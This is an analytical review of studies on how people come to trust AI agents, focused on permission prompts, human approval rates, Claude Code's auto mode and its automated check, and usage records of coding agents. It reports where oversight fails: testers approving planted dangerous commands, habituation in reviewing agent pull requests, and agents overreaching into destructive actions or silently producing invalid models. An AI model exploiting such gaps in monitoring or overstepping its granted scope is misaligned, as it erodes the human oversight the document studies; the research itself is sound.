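Slow updating seems to conflict with a well-known finding that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to forecast from application data how well business students had done. Participants bet a bonus on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts beforehand and 2.49 among those who had seen it make 15. People who had seen only their own forecasts lost little confidence in themselves, although their errors were larger than the model's.

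Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies of whether people would bet on a model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. This happened even in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

The two findings are compatible because the studies used different benchmarks. Biswas and colleagues compared people with Bayes' rule, while Dietvorst and colleagues compared reactions to a machine with reactions to a person. Someone can learn slowly from all mistakes and still lose more confidence in a machine than in a colleague after a mistake. Lost confidence doesn't fully explain the preference for the human, since most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human.

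Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people across a range of estimation and forecasting tasks. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human if they hadn't yet seen the model make forecasts. Many people seem to start with high expectations of a machine and lower them once it errs. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A developer who can edit a model's fix before it goes live may therefore tolerate more errors than one who can only accept or reject it.

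In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch a generative AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

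Under the auction's rules, the best bid is whatever the chance is worth. If participants had taken the success rate they saw at face value, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their actual bids fell by only 6 cents, while the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, which could explain why bids were low overall, but slow updating better explains why four extra failures made so little difference.

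Anthis and colleagues found a difference of about one cent between the effects of failures on easy and hard diagrams, which could have been due to chance. They had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more. In four experiments, however, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that the kind of mistake mattered: people relied less on an algorithm after it made blatant mistakes, meaning ones that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise.

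*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) helps explain the mixed results. Participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible cut its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone who was easy to see cut it by about 12 more. If most of the drop in ratings comes from making any mistake, experiments can easily miss the smaller effect of how silly the mistake looks.

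The same participants rated the AI no higher for finding fifteen people than for finding one, possibly because a flawless performance already earned close to the top rating. The result still suggests that people who rate a model by impression could give a short record without errors as much credit as a long one.

### From a few answers to everything a model can do

Nobody can try a model on every job before using it, so people must generalise. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard benchmarks.

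For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about whether it would answer the other correctly. A wrong answer had an estimated 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. People also generalised in ways that didn't match the models' performance. After seeing Llama 2, an older model from Meta, solve a problem about household saving, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

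This kind of mismatch can make a better model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who concludes that the second model is good at mathematics will give it single-variable calculus too, and will get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic. The shop team could make the same mistake with model A if its success on hard tickets led them to trust it with database migrations.

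Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's beliefs matched what each could do. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and the weakest model, Alpaca, scored 0.466. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

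That reversal is slight. Wrong answers are weighted so heavily that the score depends almost entirely on how much people believed in answers that turned out to be wrong, and the figures imply that this belief averaged a little over 60% for every model. The scores also come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and use a statistical model to stand in for people's beliefs. They are stronger evidence that people couldn't tell where any model was weak than that the more capable models misled them most. All eight models are long out of date, so the ranking has little bearing on current ones.

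Other experiments suggest that the underlying habit is common. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged a language model by what humans find difficult. It also documents self-projection, in which people assume that an AI's choices will resemble their own. A user's sense that a model is well aligned may therefore partly reflect the user's own preferences.

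People generalise from one AI system to others. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that people who watched one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an immoral act by one AI lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, while an immoral act by one person did not lower their opinion of people in general.

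If model A deleted a customer's files, a shop's team might trust model B less, even though B's record hadn't changed. That could be reasonable if both models run in the same harness and the harness allowed the deletion, but it would be a mistake if only A was at fault.

### When the work feels better than it is

Participants in most of these experiments found out whether the AI was right. At work, people often judge AI by how the job felt, which can mislead them badly. The best-known evidence is a 2025 randomised trial of professional open-source developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 20% slower, according to *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026).

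The slowdown no longer applies, because coding agents have improved a great deal since then. The gap between how much users felt the tools helped and the measured effect may have lasted longer, since better tools do not automatically make users better at judging their effect.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from the spring of 2025 in which 20 students solved programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested code, and with OpenHands, an agent that could write files and run commands itself. With the agent, correctness rose by 35% on average, and the students spent about half as much of their own time. The study compared two AI tools, so it doesn't contradict METR's trial. The students also had trouble understanding what the agent had produced, which would make it harder for them to judge when to trust it.

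Ma and colleagues examined that problem by giving 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. When the researchers tried the task with a single prompt, the agent invented a substitute for the missing information from some of the columns, then used the same columns to predict it, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Fifteen participants trained a model. Eleven of the models had this fault, and none of the eleven who submitted them noticed.

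The researchers measured participants' trust in AI before the session. People who trusted AI more ended the session more confident in their work (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged and more satisfied, but the researchers did not score their work as more complete or valid.

Participants with more data-science experience scored 51% on average when asked how their own models worked, compared with 22% for the others. However, three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the job to several subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. In general, participants who stayed more involved understood more but completed less work.

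People also misjudged how involved they were. Before the session, participants rated how much they usually take part when working with an agent, and observers later rated what they actually did. Seven of the twelve novices had overstated their involvement and none had understated it. Their ratings described their usual work, though, so some of them may be more involved when the tasks are familiar.

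Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which is reasonable because the study had only 20 participants, one task and many correlations. Even so, the findings are a reason for caution if a team relies on whichever developer has used a model most, because that developer's confidence is weak evidence of the quality of the work unless somebody has checked it separately.

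### Believing an agent is competent and letting it act

In Biswas and colleagues' study, participants only chose whose answer to use. An agent also acts, and people can object to an action even when they think the agent did it well. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. In their OpenClaw study, all 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was the agent sending the message without asking, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send it and still thought it should have stopped for a review. Eight were surprised when it saved a file while planning a schedule, even though the schedule was useful.

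These students trusted the agent differently from task to task, which seems at odds with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people might carry over a general sense of an agent's competence, while how much control they want depends on the action. That fits both studies and would also be sensible. For example, the shop team could believe that model A writes excellent code and still refuse to let it email customers.

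The student study can't confirm this explanation. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may have been due to the quality of the agent's work. The version tested also sent emails without showing them to students, who might have reacted differently if they had seen the emails first.

### From an hour in a laboratory to months of use

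Biswas and colleagues could identify some causes because they controlled what every participant saw. They scripted the AI's answers to keep its accuracy fixed, and randomised the order of tasks to test how experience with one affected beliefs in the next. But they used each accuracy level for only one task, so the design can't separate the effect of a 30% success rate from the effect of working on grammar, which people may have felt able to do themselves.

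The scripts also placed the AI's errors at random within each task. A real model's errors often cluster on certain inputs, which a regular user might learn to avoid. Participants saw the right answer within moments, whereas developers find out about some failures late or not at all.

The stakes were also low. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £3 for the whole session, and no error was much worse than any other. Even if one trial in 1,000 had contained a disaster, 97% of participants would have finished their 30 trials without seeing one. The experiment therefore can't show how people judge the risk of rare, severe errors, or how their trust changes after a model erases something important.

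Another difference from real work is that participants saw the AI's answer even when they chose to answer for themselves, so they kept learning about it. A developer who stops using a model gets no more evidence about it, so unjustified distrust could last indefinitely. A developer who trusts a model too much will at least keep encountering its failures, and may notice some of them.

Ten trials are also too few to show whether people who update slowly eventually reach an accurate belief. Suppose someone starts out believing that an AI is right 60% of the time on a task where it is right 30% of the time. If each new result moves their belief half as far as Bayes' rule would move it from its current value, the belief will eventually reach 30%, but later than it should. If each change is instead 0.52 of the change an ideal observer starting from the same 60% would make, the belief will settle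 at about 44%, however long the person uses the AI. Researchers would have to follow people for months to tell these two patterns apart. Usage records cover months and show approvals changing with experience, but nobody assigned the tasks or models in them at random.

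## Experiments on whether human approval catches dangerous actions

A team that stops approving each of its agent's actions loses whatever protection those approvals gave. Experimenters can measure that protection by planting dangerous actions among ordinary ones and counting how many of the dangerous ones people reject.

Anthropic published the largest experiment of this kind in August 2026, when it was about to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the prompt.

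Testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they rejected just 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch.

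Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the later figure might partly reflect the kind of tester who clicks through 50 prompts quickly.

### What approval rates can show

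Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Careful and careless reviewers can both have approval rates this high when nearly all requests are safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Someone who rejects 3% at random approves 97%, and has a 97% chance of approving the dangerous one.

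Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't accept everything they are shown, but this rate doesn't show how carefully they read permission prompts. A user may reject a plan to change just one of its many choices, whereas a prompt often concerns a single command that few people would object to.

Approval rates that rise with experience are also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

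Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. That doesn't follow, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might sensibly inspect its work less, and better code would attract fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the code improved, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it did.

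### Harm in sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, with 7 for harm such as deleting rows from a production database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

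All of these sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged them for review. That selection alone could create a gap between the two modes. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each cause serious harm. If the pipeline flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all twelve harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although the two modes are equally safe. The selection could also have hidden part of a real gap. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic did not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

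Users also chose between auto mode and manual approval at the time, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The grading model may also have misjudged what users wanted. Someone who reads a prompt and approves it has agreed to the action, even if they didn't ask for it beforehand. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but is much weaker evidence about what approval prevents.

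### Whether developers would do better on their own work

The testers had little reason to worry about the outcome, because the code wasn't theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful than usual, but probably not as careful as they would have been with their own work at risk.

Developers report checking riskier requests more carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, and 76.6% said they take more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully in general, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

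Higher stakes don't always go with closer review. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, including 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve at least one kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and that difference could be due to chance.

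Real users have one advantage over the testers, because they know what they meant by the request. In its earlier report, Anthropic tested the automated check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of the code, but that user would know whether they had. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

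People can also do much better than 13.6% under favourable conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independently funded experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by buying a pass to an airport lounge or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

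Participants had an easier task than a developer would. Yan described every action in plain language, the whole study took participants about 11 minutes on average, and more than a third of the requests were overreach. Some of the overreach was mild enough that approving it wasn't clearly a mistake. Of the 34 people asked to approve or reject each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

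### How far to trust the figure of 89%

Anthropic sells the product that performed best in its own comparison, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the tester study. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that constant approval clearly doesn't produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

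A detection rate means little without a rate of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers rejected. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that its employees were using, so that version wasn't catching dangerous actions by blocking a large share of all actions.

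Outside researchers got much worse results from a version available in the spring of 2026. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the scope or risk of the task uncertain. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Among the actions the automated check reviewed, it let through 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

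Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work they tested and don't think the two results conflict. They compared auto mode with the correct decisions rather than with human reviewers, so people might have done just as badly on the same requests. Anthropic has also changed the check since then. Even so, a team can't assume the check will catch 89% of the dangerous actions in its own work, especially if its instructions are often vague.

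### Why rare dangers are hard to notice

Human-factors researchers described this kind of failure long before coding agents existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley wrote that relying too much on automation can lead people to monitor it badly. They found that monitoring depends on a person's workload, on how reliable and consistent the machine is, and on how noticeably it displays its state. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A developer who answers an agent's prompts while writing something else is in that position.

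A reliable agent makes the reviewer's job harder, because every safe request gives the reviewer more reason to expect that the next one will be safe. Close reading also rarely finds anything. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the reviewer will read for about 28 hours, on average, to reach a dangerous one. A reviewer who stops reading will usually see no bad result for a long time. Every session in the tester study contained a dangerous command, presumably a far higher rate than most developers encounter, so people may catch an even smaller share in ordinary work.

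Parasuraman and Riley also described how people neglect automation that gives false alarms, often because its designers haven't considered how rare the danger is. Permission prompts have the same problem. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the agent asks about all of them, 999 of the prompts are false alarms. A check that blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones would stop about five of those 1,000 actions, and nearly one in five of its blocks would be justified. Someone reviewing only the blocked actions would have much more reason to read each one.

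Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. One group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant should always go ahead, always ask or never act. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people asked to approve every action. The groups aren't fully comparable, because participants' own rules determined which actions they saw and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Still, if fatigue alone explained why people approve overreach, the group that saw fewer prompts would have approved a smaller share of it.

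A visible failure can make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the supplied tests did not catch, and in two others the tests visibly failed. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

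When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught it 12 times out of 24. When they did one task with correct code in between, they caught it 1 time out of 11, though those 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure, so a larger test is needed to show whether a visible failure briefly improves detection. Finding a bug also differs from refusing a command, because a reviewer can run the code and see what it does before accepting it.

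Even an attentive reader may not get enough information from a permission prompt to judge whether an action is dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. Of the 290 reports it analyses, 31 involved an approval prompt that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. Plain descriptions of consequences may partly explain why people did better in Yan's experiment, although Yan didn't test their effect separately.

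### What the shop team would lose

The value of approval to the shop team depends on who was doing the approving. Suppose that a developer watched model B during its 750 sessions and rejected a fraction c of its dangerous actions. If the model behaves the same way without the developer, and nothing else stops those actions, the rate of harm will be 1/(1 − c) times as high:

| Share of dangerous actions the developer catches | Rate of harm without the developer |
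|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study | 1.16 times as high |
| 59.6%, as in Yan's experiment | 2.5 times as high |
| 95% | 20 times as high |

The clean record is almost as good evidence about unsupervised sessions as about supervised ones if the developer was as inattentive as the testers, but it could hide most of the risk if the developer was very careful. The team can start to find out which is the case by reviewing the prompts the developer rejected.

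## What usage records show about the autonomy people grant

The companies that run coding agents can see how often people let an agent act without asking for approval. Their records cover far more work than any experiment, and the work is real, so users have something to lose. But users choose their own settings, tasks and models, so a change in the records usually has several possible explanations.

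Anthropic used two sets of records in its February 2026 study of autonomy. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. These calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link them into sessions. The second set came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but nearly all the work there is software. To protect privacy, Anthropic had its model Claude classify the records instead of having researchers read them.

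### How habits change with experience

Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the user approved no actions by hand. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

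Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they move from checking each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the auto-approval and interruption rates are averages over everyone at a given level of experience, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input.

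In a sample of 500,000 cases, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are paying some attention, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a dangerous command before it ran.

Auto-approval could have risen without anyone coming to trust the agent more. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before reaching that many. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve everything and the rest never do. If the auto-approvers are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the people who get there.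 Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise comes from this kind of selection.

New users also started with manual approval at the time, so some of the rise may reflect people finding a setting they already wanted. If trust did grow, the records don't show whether it was warranted, since even 750 sessions without a problem reveal little about rare failures.

### How risky the actions are

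In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes mistakenly labelled calls as having human involvement, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But some customers may review the work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

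Anthropic counted by action, which makes irreversible actions look rarer than counting by job would. If an agent takes 100 actions in a job, and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of jobs will include at least one. The real share is probably lower, because such actions tend to cluster in certain kinds of work. The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file.

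People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical in long jobs, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. The shop team's plan resembles deploying fixes to live web applications, one of the riskier groups Anthropic lists, which averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. The riskiest group listed, disguised backdoors for stealing API keys, averaged 6.0 for risk, but Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest actions came from security tests.

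### Whether models could handle more autonomy than they get

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of its evidence is the length of the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that something other than the models' abilities had been limiting their length.

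Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on its internal users' hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It also cites an outside estimate from METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes.

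Anthropic points out that METR's figure isn't directly comparable with turn length, because it measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. If an agent can do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, a 42-minute turn may already involve more work than METR's tasks. A 50% success rate is also far too low for unattended work unless failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

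Running time is a poor measure of autonomy because a faster model shortens a turn and a command that hangs lengthens it. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, but this doesn't show that people trusted the models less. Better models could still have caused the smooth growth in turn length, since people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

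The figures from Anthropic's staff are more relevant because they record whether tasks succeeded, though Claude made that judgement. Success rose as interventions fell, which is what would happen if people gave the model more freedom as fast as it improved, so the figures aren't evidence that people were holding it back.

None of this evidence measures how often long unattended runs cause serious harm, so users who limit a model's autonomy may be right to do so. The idea that models can handle more autonomy than people grant them is most plausible for work that is easy to check and undo, such as code on a separate branch, and has much less support for changes to a live online shop.

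OpenAI's data help separate the size of a task from the time an agent spends on it. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request that a sample of individual users sent to Codex. The share of these users who sent at least one request estimated to take a person more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated to take more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. People who send more requests are more likely to send at least one large one, but volume alone would explain the eight-hour increase only if users had sent about 14 times as many requests.

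People therefore seem to be delegating larger jobs. But the estimates cover only what users asked Codex to do, not whether it succeeded or how many of its actions they approved.

Running times varied widely. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. About 29% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point that week, while roughly two-thirds of users outside the company never ran two at once.

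Johnston and colleagues argue that people would use Codex in similar ways everywhere if the model's ability were all that mattered. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and many colleagues to learn from. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in the spring, during a company-wide effort to adopt it. The company's encouragement probably contributed more to such a fast rise than each person's own experience of the agent did.

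### Permission settings and the change of default

Permission settings seem closer to a deliberate decision about trust. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The company also found that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

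Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run anything, which it considers essentially the same. A user might write such a rule just to let the agent run tests, without realising that a Python program can also delete files. The bypass figure is also ambiguous, because some people use that mode only in a disposable environment where there is little to damage.

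OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". By April, an AI reviewer handled approvals for most use of Codex's desktop app within OpenAI, measured in tokens.

On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had pinned a default kept it, and some who had chosen another setting got a one-time offer to switch. Before then, users had to take some step to let an agent work without asking for approval, even if they did so only out of impatience. New users can now run an agent this way without having thought about permissions.

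Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new users want the agent to work without asking and 700 want to approve each action, but only half of each group change a setting. If manual approval is the default, 150 people will let the agent work without asking. If auto mode is the default, 650 will, although nobody's trust has changed.

Auto mode ignores any existing rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so the agent can have less freedom in auto mode than under manual approval with the same settings file. A person who accepts auto mode may be trusting the automated check more than the model.

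After the change, users who return to manual approval or turn on the bypass mode are more informative than those who keep the default. But they may have reasons for switching other than how much they trust the model, such as annoyance at the check's false alarms.

The change could still help show how auto mode affects the rate of serious accidents. Enterprise and API customers stayed on the old default for longer, and individual users didn't choose when the switch happened, so Anthropic could compare that rate on each group of plans before and after August 14. This would be better evidence than comparing people who chose auto mode with people who didn't. The same selection problem affects Anthropic's report that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, since the most productive teams may have been the first to turn it on.

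Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that more developers using Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, are letting agents commit code without a manual step. Their share rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Gergely takes this to mean that these developers no longer check the code themselves, and notes that the rise came around the release of two new models.

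Cursor's own design may have contributed to these usage figures. A release on February 17, 2026 removed a setting that one user had relied on to stop the editor from accepting the agent's edits automatically. In the company forum thread *Cursor Keeps Auto-Accepting Its Own Changes* (2026), Cursor confirmed a bug that could accept some edits before the user could review them. According to a reply in another thread, *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, the default in Cursor's new agent window has also moved from approving each change towards reviewing a whole session. Neither thread shows how much these changes affected the figures.

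### Who reviews agents' code in public repositories

Code that nobody checked in the editor may still get a review before it joins a project. On GitHub, outsiders can see whether a pull request had a human reviewer before someone merged it (added it to the project). Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), an index of coding agents' public activity, reports that 44.3% of the agent-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer, compared with 54.5% in July and August. The index covers projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

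| Agent | Merged with no human reviewer, May–June | Merged with no human reviewer, July–August | Share of pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 12.5% | 29.3% | 66.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 21.7% | 20.5% | 80.5% |
| Devin | 58.3% | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 61.3% | 68.0% | 87.1% |
| Jules | 62.5% | Not published | 43.3% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 55.6% | 91.5% |

The May–June sample is too small to show that developers trust Claude Code and Codex most. It has only 230 pull requests, or about 38 per agent, so an individual agent's figure could be off by around 16 points through chance alone. The overall rise is also doubtful. Across the five agents with figures for both periods, the simple average rose only from 44% to 48%. The rest of the rise may be due largely to the addition of another agent, ZCode, whose merged pull requests had no human reviewer 87% of the time.

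Amplifying doesn't count a pull request's author as a reviewer. If a developer has an agent write a change, reads every line, and then opens and merges the pull request under their own name, the change counts as having no human reviewer. If the developer instead assigns the task to Copilot, which opens the pull request itself, the developer can count as a reviewer for doing the same reading. Amplifying also warns that a high merge rate combined with a low review rate doesn't mean a second person approved the work.

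The public record also covers different parts of each agent's use. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* notes that much of Copilot's business is in companies' private code. Cursor's pull requests come only from its background agents and exclude most of the work people do in its editor.

How often a human reviews the same agent's work depends heavily on the kind of project. In May and June, 87.5% of Cursor's merged pull requests in larger or organisation-owned projects had a human reviewer, compared with 60% across all projects. For Devin, the figures were 41.7% and 18.3%.

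The larger AIDev dataset supports the same point. It contains 932,791 agent-written pull requests collected from GitHub in 2025, though researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex wrote 21,799 of that subset and Claude Code only 459, so an average over all the agents mostly reflects how people used Codex in 2025.

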